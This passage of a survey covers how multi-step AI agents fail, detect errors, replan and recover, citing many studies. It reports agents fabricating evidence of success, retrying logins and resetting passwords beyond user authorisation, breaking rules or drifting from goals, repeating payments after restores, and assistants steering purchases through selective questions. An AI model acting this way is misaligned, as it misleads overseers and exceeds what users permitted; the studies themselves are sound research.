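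The study also found a problem with the Who&When data. In 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The experts had attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. This finding came from a text search of all 184 runs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

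The researchers had no human labels to compare with Claude's full records, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them. The sample wasn't random. All the runs involved questions or programming in sandboxes (closed test environments), so the study can't show what happens when an agent sends a real email or payment. The automatically generated teams also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

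### How failures change as tasks get longer

The Villanova study mixes tasks of different lengths, so it can't show whether longer tasks fail for different reasons. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark designed to test this by lengthening tasks in a controlled way.

A task's intrinsic horizon is the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from searching, filtering by price and sorting by rating through to checkout. If an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps clicking the wrong button, the task's horizon is still eight, so the measure separates the length of the task from the inefficiency of the agent.

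HORIZON lengthens tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as extra permission checks, or by combining several tasks into one. The length of a combined task is the sum of the separate lengths plus any actions needed to coordinate them, so two eight-action purchases with two extra checks would have a length of 18.

Researchers collected over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell sharply in every domain as tasks got longer, but at different points. Web agents failed after small extensions, and robots declined steeply from the start, while agents working with operating systems and databases handled longer tasks before their success dropped.

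If the chance of error were the same at every step, success would fall fastest at first as tasks got longer. Success that stays fairly stable and then collapses suggests instead that steps become harder as the task grows. The arithmetic experiments in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also suggest this, because models were less accurate on the same steps when the task was longer. However, extending a task by one level can add several actions, so the shape of the success curve is only weak evidence.

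A model sorted the failures into seven categories: changes in the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, accumulated earlier errors, forgetting, and memory limits. One run could belong to several. The researchers distinguish forgetting, when an agent ignores something still in its context, from a memory limit, when the information has dropped out. For example, a shopping agent forgets if it filters for new items and later puts a refurbished one in the basket. A larger context window might fix a memory limit, but not this mistake.

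Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible because longer tasks have more subtasks to arrange and more text to track. But the paper's main breakdown of failures is by domain rather than length, so the size of the shift is unclear. Across all lengths, memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of failures.

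The labels were fairly consistent in a small test. Two experts who labelled 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The model and one expert agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.84, but this doesn't show who was right when the experts disagreed.

### Catching errors while they can still be fixed

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied both successful and failed coding-agent runs. The 1,794 runs used seven models and three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, and 1,184 of them failed. Claude drafted labels for the failed runs, then two people checked each of these runs and decided the final labels.

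The median failed run lasted 27 steps. At the median, the decisive error came at step 7, the agent passed the point of no recovery around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. These medians were calculated separately, and within individual runs the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step.

In one run, an agent tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. The mistake became visible only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository. Printing the current folder's name after step 2 would have exposed the mistake.

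In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information available to it. The most common cause was acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%). As in the Villanova study, most decisive errors didn't come from a lack of ability.

Mistakes alone didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, because 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs also received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. This difference doesn't prove that responding caused the success, since easier tasks may produce clearer signals, but it fits the Villanova finding about unused evidence.

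Agents also fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at the point from which they never recovered. A verifier that relies on the agent's final report is therefore most likely to be misled when the run has already failed.

The researchers then tested whether another model could detect failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judged whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. It detected 18.2% of the cases that had when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Adding the requirements raised its detection rate for errors that involved ignoring one from 3% to 22%. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery.

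This result limits what we can conclude from the Villanova figures. An annotator reading a complete run found contradicting evidence in 72% of failures, but a monitor reading an unfinished one missed most of them. Giving a verifier the original requirements clearly helps, but a verifier checking an unfinished run still can't see what happens later in it.

### What better checking gains

An example from Wang, Wen and colleagues shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step. Once it contains an error, each step brings a 5% chance of permanent failure and some chance of repair. Without repairs, 11% of runs survive 100 steps. Survival rises to 31% with a 5% chance of repair per step, and to 64% with a 25% chance. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in all three cases.

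Rahman and colleagues found that whether agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on the feedback they get from their environment. They studied 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line work and biology, in which people had labelled the first mistake. In software repair, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of those runs, because failing tests exposed the errors. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%, because they had less feedback to guide a repair. The researchers treat these recovery figures as preliminary. They suggest that a useful check has to help the agent fix an error as well as detect it.

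Finding the first mistake in a failed run is hard even when a model can read the complete run. The best of six large models identified the exact step where it occurred in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the models made different kinds of errors. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not actually failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failures.

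The researchers trained a much smaller model, Scout, specifically to find errors. To score how well it judged the steps in failed runs, they multiplied its success rate on correct steps by its success rate on wrong ones. A model that called every step correct would score 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two rates would give it (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 even though it found no errors. Scout located first mistakes better than the large models did.

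They then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. But a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8%, so the gain over the best single agent was only six tasks.

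These gains also require several complete attempts per task, about five on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench. Choosing the best attempt doesn't undo what the others did, so the method is better suited to changing code in separate copies of a repository than to making bookings or sending emails.

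## How progress is tracked and plans are revised

Detecting an error helps only if the system then changes the right thing. If an agent finds a hotel full, it can try another. But if it has been searching the wrong dates, switching hotels won't fix the problem, because its flight search is wrong too.

### Deciding what to change

A system needs a record of what it expected to notice that a plan has gone wrong. Before the Oslo hotel search, the record might be "at least three rooms under €260 within walking distance of the meeting". After the search, the harness or the model compares the result with that record. The agent continues if they match and otherwise has five main options.

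| Response | When it fits | Oslo example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault is probably temporary | The hotel site times out during a search |
| Repair part of the plan | One subtask fails but the rest still holds | The chosen hotel is full |
| Make a new plan | Several subtasks relied on a false assumption | The meeting is in Bergen, not Oslo |
| Ask a person | The choice needs their preference or permission | The cheapest trip costs €530, not €500 |
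| Stop | No remaining plan is worth its cost | The organiser has cancelled the meeting |

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models part of this choice by comparing the value of each option. The value of repairing a plan falls as more of it breaks, while the values of making a new plan and of giving up stay the same. Suppose the finished trip is worth 100, repairing each broken subtask subtracts 10, and making a new plan subtracts 35. Repair is then better with three broken subtasks (70 against 65), but a new plan is better with four (65 against 60). If a new plan is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair the old one or give up.

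The agent has to estimate how much of the plan is broken, though, and a single false belief can affect subtasks that look fine.

### Magentic-One's two loops

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that tracks progress and revises its plans using two nested loops and two written records. An orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

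In the outer loop, the orchestrator writes a "task ledger" that lists known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. It then adds a plan that assigns steps to agents. Listing guesses separately lets the agents use them without treating them as facts.

In the inner loop, the orchestrator fills in a "progress ledger" before each step by answering five questions:

- Is the request complete?
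- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. When the counter goes above two, the orchestrator returns to the outer loop, reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the ledger and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start on the new plan. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts.

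Suppose the task ledger contains the guess that an Oslo hotel takes online bookings, and the browsing agent can't find a booking form. After three steps without progress, the orchestrator can record that the guess was wrong and plan to email the hotel instead. Clearing the contexts removes the record of failed clicks, but also anything useful that the orchestrator didn't copy into the ledger.

The counter responds to a lack of progress, so it can miss a team that is progressing towards the wrong goal. If the ledger has the wrong meeting date, the agents can find a flight and a hotel for the wrong day without stalling.

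The 2024 system, using GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved 38% of GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, files and code, while people solved 92%. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the score is mainly of historical interest. In a test with GPT-4o, replacing the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent acted next reduced performance by 31%. The simpler orchestrator also had no plan, loop detection or explicit instructions for the other agents, so the test doesn't show how much the ledgers themselves helped.

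The counter didn't prevent repetition either. In an automated analysis of the logs, persistent unproductive actions were the most common problem. During development, agents that couldn't log in to a test website kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. A revised plan can therefore go beyond what the user authorised.

*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) uses a stricter ledger with four fields for each task: an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that the fields are complete and that every pending task has an owner, but a complete entry can still be false.

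### When a result contradicts a belief

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. The agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered products by email and told a subagent when to restock the machine.

Many runs went wrong because the agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and the agent treated the goods as delivered when that day began, although they could arrive later in the day. It then told the subagent to restock, and the subagent reported that the items weren't in storage.

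That error contradicts the agent's belief about the delivery. The table shows two ways it could respond, with an invented order of 60 drinks.

| Stored information | Changing only the next action | Correcting the belief too |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Arrived | Due today, not confirmed |
| Storage | 60 drinks | No drinks until delivery |
| Cause of the error | A fault in the machine, or a dishonest supplier | The drinks haven't arrived |
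| Next action | Restock again or complain | Wait for the delivery email, then restock |

To correct the belief fully, the agent has to find everything it derived from "the order has arrived". That includes the stock count, its explanation for the error and any sales forecast based on those drinks. This is easier if the ledger records where each belief came from and which other beliefs depend on it. Otherwise the model has to find the connections by rereading its context.

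In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made this correction. It decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and then wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime. It kept changing what it did without revising the false belief. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the failed runs where agents responded to a problem.

In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but later recovered. More than 800 messages after the declaration, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It concluded that the goods had arrived after that attempt, restocked the machine and made some sales.

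On Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and all nine models tested had runs that derailed. These models are now old, and the test has successors, including Vending-Bench 2, which covers a full simulated year according to *AutoVend* (2026).

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents failed because their contexts filled up. Across the models, the day the context reached its 30,000-token limit was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled. Growing input therefore can't be the whole explanation. Lost information might still be part of it, because the oldest messages drop out once the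 context is full.

### How often to plan

An agent that rarely replans may follow a plan long after it has stopped making sense. Constant replanning also has drawbacks. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) lists three: it uses tokens, takes time, and causes instability when a new plan redirects the agent before it has finished following the old one. Replanning is worthwhile when the expected improvement outweighs the three combined.

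Researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search problem where the agent could see only nearby parts of a graph. They had it plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. In both settings, it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the graph search, it retraced its path most often when it planned at every step.

A simple calculation shows why the best interval can lie between the extremes. Suppose a plan costs as much as c ordinary steps, and each step has a small chance h of making the plan obsolete. An agent that plans every k steps spends c/k per step on planning. An obsolete plan goes unnoticed for about k/2 steps, which wastes about hk/2 per step. The total overhead is therefore roughly

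c/k + hk/2,

which is smallest when k = √(2c/h).

If making a plan takes two steps and the plan has a 1% chance of becoming obsolete at each step, it is best to replan every 20 steps. The overhead is then about 20%, compared with about 200% for replanning at every step and 33% for replanning every 60 steps. An agent that noticed immediately whenever a plan became obsolete, and replanned only then, would have an overhead of 2%, not counting the effort of checking.

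The best interval between replans can also be a single step, if plans take little computation and quickly go out of date. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that pushes a block, using a learned model of how the block moves. It completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. Replanning at every step required 3.8 times as many replans as replanning every four steps. A language model's plans usually take more computation, and *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that they also take longer as the context grows.

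An agent can replan when something contradicts its expectations, rather than at fixed intervals. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested this in tasks where an agent works with a partner. The agent interrupted its current action when its partner's behaviour contradicted its beliefs about that partner. It usually replanned a few times per run. Agents that replanned on a schedule or after generic events earned similar rewards, but typically replanned tens of times, and sometimes more than a hundred. This approach works only for contradictions the agent can detect. For example, an agent that never recorded an expected delivery time wouldn't notice a late delivery.

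Paglieri and colleagues found that telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because models tended to plan always or never. They therefore trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, first by having it imitate 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. They then used reinforcement learning to reward progress in the game and penalize the tokens in each plan.

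Without the first stage, a model that could choose when to plan did worse than one trained never to plan. With both stages, it did better than a model that had the same training without plans. It also scored slightly higher than the 70B model, which hadn't had this training (0.387 against 0.379), while generating 85% fewer tokens. The smaller model had been trained on this game, so the comparison doesn't show that it would plan better on other tasks.

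Training may also reduce the need for written plans. When the researchers raised the penalty for planning, the model planned less without losing much performance. They suggest it had learned to make some planning decisions without writing them out. This leaves people without a written plan to inspect or change.

### How compaction drops rules

Even an agent that replans at the right moments needs to remember its goal and its constraints. Compaction, which shortens an agent's history to save space, can remove a rule while keeping the task it applied to.

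Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. In each run, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then did a long stretch of ordinary work before receiving a request that would require breaking the rule. Software checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Each condition below had 189 runs across nine tasks.

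| Condition | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent never received the rule | 47% |
| The rule stayed in the full context | 0% |
| The harness compacted the history once | 30% |
| The harness compacted it but restored the exact rule | 0% |

The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's rate was only 37% when it was given no rule at all, which Chen takes as a sign that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But with 27 runs in each condition, the difference is only six runs and could be due to chance.

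Further tests show that models broke rules mainly because the summary left them out. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in a long, uncompacted context. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the researcher gave it a summary without the rule, and in no runs when the researcher added the rule back to the same summary. It also broke rules more often with summaries written by DeepSeek (53% of runs) than with its own (7%).

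Compaction raised violations of organisation-specific rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules that models often follow without being told, such as not deleting a production database. A test that covers only obvious dangers could therefore miss most of the increase.

Shorter summaries left out more rules. As the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. After four rounds of compaction, it reached 78%. Chen deliberately set tight limits and made a forbidden request after compaction, so these figures aren't estimates of how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

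Pinning, the remedy in the last row of the table, keeps rules outside the text that the harness compacts, then inserts them after compaction. It added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions. But the harness has to identify what to pin, and a traveller's remark about a bad knee may matter to the choice of hotel without looking like a rule. The system also needs a trusted way to change pinned rules, because a model can't reliably tell whether a message cancelling one comes from the operator.

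### How goals drift

Agents can also lose track of a goal that is still in their context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal is present but the model no longer connects it to the right object. For example, pinning the €500 limit wouldn't stop an agent from applying it to the flights alone instead of the whole trip.

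Other text in an agent's context can also outweigh a rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. In one experiment, the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code favoured the checks. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but had broken it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed it.

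The models generally broke rules more readily when doing so made the code safer or more private. A developer might sometimes welcome this, but it makes it harder to predict whether the agent will follow instructions. In one case, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction, abandoning a privacy rule after reading comments about the usefulness of personal data.

A temporary subgoal can also displace the original goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents managing a simulated share portfolio. Their main goal was to reduce emissions, but they first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers then measured whether the agents bought low-emission shares and sold the others.

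Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly returned to the original goal even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

The researchers tested whether length alone was responsible by replacing the profit phase with filler text of the same length, which mostly caused much less drift. When they instead replaced the agent's past responses with random sentences, drift increased with the number of those responses. They conclude that agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

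Newer models resist goal drift better in their own runs. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost none over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when simulated messages pushed them towards another goal. But several models drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. An agent that receives another agent's full trajectory may therefore copy the other's mistakes along with its knowledge.

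In one version of the test, most models identified that the goal had changed and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares they had inherited. Like the vending-machine agents, they changed their later actions without correcting what was already there.

Drift is hard to measure outside such tests because a good agent should change its subgoals when circumstances change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no standard way to distinguish acceptable adaptation from drift. If the Oslo agent books a video call instead of a flight, it may have found a better way to attend the meeting, or it may have dropped the traveller's preference for going in person.

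### Why restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo an action

When a run goes wrong, the harness can return the agent to a checkpoint, an earlier saved state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's knowledge from the state of the world. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's knowledge, but it doesn't unsend an email or reverse a payment. The agent may then repeat the action because it has no record of it.

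Many services guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label sent with each request. If a bank receives the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of making another payment. This works when a program saves the key and sends it again. But a restored agent may rewrite the request with a new key, and the bank will treat it as a new payment.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether restoring a checkpoint makes an agent repeat a payment, using a simulated bank and an agent running Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs where a checkpoint was restored after a payment, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They placed the checkpoints where a repeat was likely, so the test shows how the fault works but not how common it is. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated actions or related problems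 for all of them. None guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied how often recovery causes harm when the failure arises naturally. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents control by writing code. Sometimes a block of code failed after part of it had taken effect, for example by adding an item to a shopping cart. In 70.6% of nearly 1,900 such cases, the agent issued the earlier changes again.

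Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so the researchers examined 200 cases more closely. They confirmed in the apps' databases that 145 had left partial changes, and could determine what happened next in 143 of those. The agents then did harm in 30. Weighting the sample to match the full set gives an estimated rate of 24.6%. The harm was a duplicate in 20 cases, a deletion in four and a wrong new change in six, such as ordering the wrong product. It remained at the end of the run in all 30 cases.

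The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Almost all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and some agents might have ordered the wrong product even without an earlier failure.

### Preventing and repairing harmful actions

Several safeguards can help, but they cover different failures.

| Safeguard | Oslo example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check before retrying | Look for an existing booking after a timeout | The airline's records may update late |
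| Reuse a saved key | Send the same key with the repeated payment | The service may ignore keys |
| Hold actions back | Check the flight and hotel together before booking either | Later steps may need a real confirmation |
| Compensate | Cancel the hotel if the flight booking fails | Cancellation may cost money or fail |
| Ask for approval | Show the traveller a non-refundable fare | The traveller may miss a problem |

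A timeout or server error doesn't prove that an action failed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gives agents rules for this situation: check whether the first attempt worked, reuse its key when retrying if possible, and ask a person before repeating an irreversible action whose result is unclear. Even a correctly reused key may not prevent a duplicate action. One publishing tool in the study supports keys for Mastodon but ignores them for other platforms.

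Asking the model to supply the keys is unreliable. In a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov with 17 cases and one model, agents did harm in six cases without keys and five with them. The agents often gave a repeated operation a new key. When the harness also blocked every change made without a key, agents did harm in seven cases, though the pilot was too small to show a real difference.

The harness could instead recognise a repeated action by its content. This would have matched every harmful change in only 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, depending on how strictly the harness compared actions. In 30 cases, it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as adding a product to a cart again after emptying it. Comparing actions with past ones also cannot stop an agent from ordering the wrong product the first time.

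Zheng and colleagues propose that, after a restore, a second model compare each action with a log of earlier ones. If the action matches one in the log, the system returns the logged result. If it differs, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could misjudge whether two actions are the same.

Holding actions back avoids some of these problems. *Cordon* (2026) collects an agent's planned external actions, checks them together and releases them only if they pass. For the Oslo trip, it could catch a total over €500 before the agent pays for anything. It is harder to use when one action depends on the real result of another, as when a visa application requires a booking reference.

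Compensation means trying to offset an action that has already happened. *SagaLLM* (2025) records which operations depend on which, so it can compensate for several in a suitable order. But according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the compensating actions and their inputs, and the model can choose wrongly. Some actions also can't be adequately compensated for, such as a mistaken email that the recipient has already read, even if a correction follows.

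*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any form of rollback. It recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If the Oslo agent later found that it had the wrong meeting date, it could then identify every booking that relied on that date, even if it couldn't get all the money back.

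## Multi-step agents in recommendation

A recommender system chooses a few items to show a person from a large catalogue, such as a shop's products or a video service's films. Most large recommenders split this job into stages that engineers choose in advance. An agent can choose the stages for each request, which lets it handle more complicated requests, but a wrong guess about the person can affect every later stage.

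### The fixed stages of an ordinary recommender

An ordinary recommender is a fixed workflow. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes its three usual stages. Candidate generation narrows a catalogue of up to billions of items to a small set. A ranking model scores each candidate, for example by how likely the person is to click on it. Re-ranking then adjusts the list for goals such as variety, fairness and revenue. Some systems add a pre-ranking stage, which, according to *DUET* (2025), has to process thousands of candidates within milliseconds.

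Engineers can test each stage separately. According to *OneRec* (2025), each stage sets an upper bound for the next. Suppose that in 80% of cases, candidate generation finds the item a person would have bought, and that the ranking model puts it in the top ten in half of those cases. The person then sees the item 40% of the time. A perfect ranking model would raise this only to 80%, because it can't choose an item it never receives.

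Improving one stage by itself can make the whole system worse. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) examined generative recommenders, which produce items directly, the way a language model produces words. Further training with reinforcement learning raised good items that were already near the top of the list but pushed others further down. This helps if people see the model's first few choices, but hurts if the model has to supply hundreds of candidates to a ranking stage.

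Some companies have tried to remove the stages. The video company Kuaishou replaced them with one generative model, and the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) puts its operating cost at 10.6% of a traditional pipeline's. But *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* points out that in the best-performing variant, the model produces many candidates and a second model chooses among them, so finding and ranking are again separate steps.

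### One gift request from start to finish

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) lists what agents can add to a recommender, including clarifying questions, plans, outside tools and lasting memory. Suppose someone writes, "I need a birthday present for my sister, who loves coffee. It can cost up to €60 and has to arrive by Friday."

| Stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Interpret | Records the price and date limits, and assumes the sister makes espresso |
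| Ask | Asks whether the present should be practical or decorative; the buyer says practical |
| Search | Finds 40 espresso accessories in two shops |
| Check | Removes those that cost over €60 with delivery or arrive after Friday, leaving six |
| Rank | Suggests a €48 tamper, a tool for pressing ground coffee, and the buyer agrees |
| Buy | Finds that the tamper has just sold out |
| Revise | Finds a similar tamper for €52 that arrives on Thursday, and asks the buyer again |

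The agent handles the sold-out tamper well. It keeps to both limits, checks the new delivery date and doesn't spend more without permission. But the sister makes filter coffee, so she has no use for a tamper.

The agent made the mistake at the first stage and carried it through each later one. Its question didn't test the assumption, and it didn't search for filter equipment, so the ranking stage had none to choose from. It checked only price and delivery. When the tamper sold out, the agent repeated the mistake by looking for something similar. The buyer might not notice either, if they don't know what a tamper is for.

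Asking how the sister makes her coffee would have been more useful, because the answer would have changed the search. The agent could also have recorded "makes espresso" as a guess, as Magentic-One does in its task ledger, and reconsidered it when the first choice sold out.

A commercial assistant can also influence a purchase through the questions it chooses to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with synthetic shoppers. An assistant that earns more from espresso equipment could ask which espresso drinks the sister likes and never mention filter coffee.

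### Two systems in detail

*Recommender AI Agent* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes InteRecAgent, which turns the ordinary stages of recommendation into tools that GPT-4 can call. One tool looks up facts about items. Two others find candidates, one by exact conditions such as a price limit and the other by similarity to items the user names. A conventional recommender model then ranks the candidates. If a user asks for puzzle games newer than Fortnite, the plan is to look up Fortnite's release date, find puzzle games released after it, and rank them using the games the user has played.

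A search can return up to 1,000 candidates, which would take up much of the model's context. InteRecAgent therefore keeps them in a separate store called the candidate bus. Each tool reads the current list, narrows it and writes it back. The list resets with each new user message, so an item removed by mistake can return. But a profile of the user's likes, dislikes and current requests carries over, and a wrong entry there can cause the item to be removed again.

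Like ReWOO, InteRecAgent saves model calls by writing its whole plan before it calls any tools. A second model then reviews the plan, the results and the answer, and can have the first model write a new plan. This review adds a model call.

RecBot, from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, runs on the homepage of a large shopping platform. Users can type commands about the products they see, such as "no luxury products above $500". One agent, the Parser, sorts each command into things the user wants and things they want to avoid, and into strict limits and looser preferences. A second agent, the Planner, decides which of four tools to use:

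- **Filter** removes products that break a strict limit.
- **Matcher** scores how well a product fits the request and the user's history.
- **Attenuator** lowers the score of products similar to what the user rejected.
- **Aggregator** adds the scores together.

The final score of a product is

α × (fit with the request) + (1 − α) × (fit with the request and history) − β × (similarity to what the user rejected).

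Here α sets the balance between the two kinds of fit, and β sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a product with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A product with values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 scores 0.6 and ranks higher, although it fits the request less well.

The Planner can skip tools it doesn't need, but people built the tools and largely fixed their order, so RecBot is closer to a fixed workflow than its two agents might suggest. Sapkota and colleagues classify recommendation as a single-agent task, and RecBot also fits that classification poorly.

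RecBot keeps a user's recorded preferences unchanged if the user seems satisfied or neutral, adds any new preference that is compatible with them, and replaces an old one only when the user explicitly contradicts it, for instance by writing "instead of" or "no longer interested in". These rules stop the system from forgetting what people want, but they also preserve wrong guesses. If RecBot had wrongly recorded that the gift should be for making espresso, a reply such as "Nice, is there a cheaper one?" would add a price preference and leave the espresso one in place.

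### Comparisons with ordinary recommenders

The best evidence from real users comes from RecBot's three-month A/B test. Tang and colleagues report that RecBot increased additions to shopping carts by 1.28%, the total value of sales by 1.40%, and the variety of product categories people clicked on by 1.44%, and reduced negative feedback by 0.71%. These gains are small but worthwhile on a platform of that size. The test doesn't show whether they came from the Planner's choice of tools or from letting people type what they wanted, so a fixed workflow with the same text box might have done as well.

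Other comparisons use records of past behaviour. *AgenticRec* (2026) trained a tool-using agent by reinforcement learning and tested it on four Amazon datasets. Overall, the agent did better than both conventional recommenders, which predict a person's next item from their earlier ones, and other recommenders based on language models. Using tools mostly worked better than reasoning alone.

*AgentRecommender* (2026) describes an agent that works for the user instead of the shop. It queries the shop's recommender repeatedly, following recommendations from item to item, to build a list that meets conditions such as a price limit. On data about films, music and household goods, it met these conditions far better than the shop's original list or a reordered version of it. Reordering couldn't help much because it can't add items, just as ranking can only order the items that candidate generation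 supplies. The comparison also favours the agent because the shop's recommender wasn't given the conditions.

Huang and colleagues mostly compared InteRecAgent with language models. The table shows how often each system found a simulated user's target item within five turns.

| System | Video games | Films | Beauty products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 78% | 79% | 15% |
| Chat-Rec: GPT-4 with one search tool | 83% | 82% | 40% |
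| InteRecAgent | 87% | 85% | 54% |

The recommender tools helped most with beauty products, which GPT-4 had little information about. The results show that these tools improve a language model's recommendations. The study didn't test a recommender without a language model in these conversations, so it can't show whether adding a language model improves a good recommender.

Agents also cost more and take longer than ordinary recommenders, which make no language-model calls. *Personalized Communication Skills for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) puts the extra cost of its method at under a cent per user, but just under a cent each for a million users is still close to $10,000. In *Less is More* (2026), one large model took a little over four seconds to respond, while an ordinary pre-ranking stage has to finish in milliseconds. Giving models a user's last 5 items instead of 50 cut the cost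 by up to 88% without a clear loss of quality. A wait of several seconds is reasonable when someone is looking for a gift, but not each time they scroll through a feed.

### The problem with simulated users

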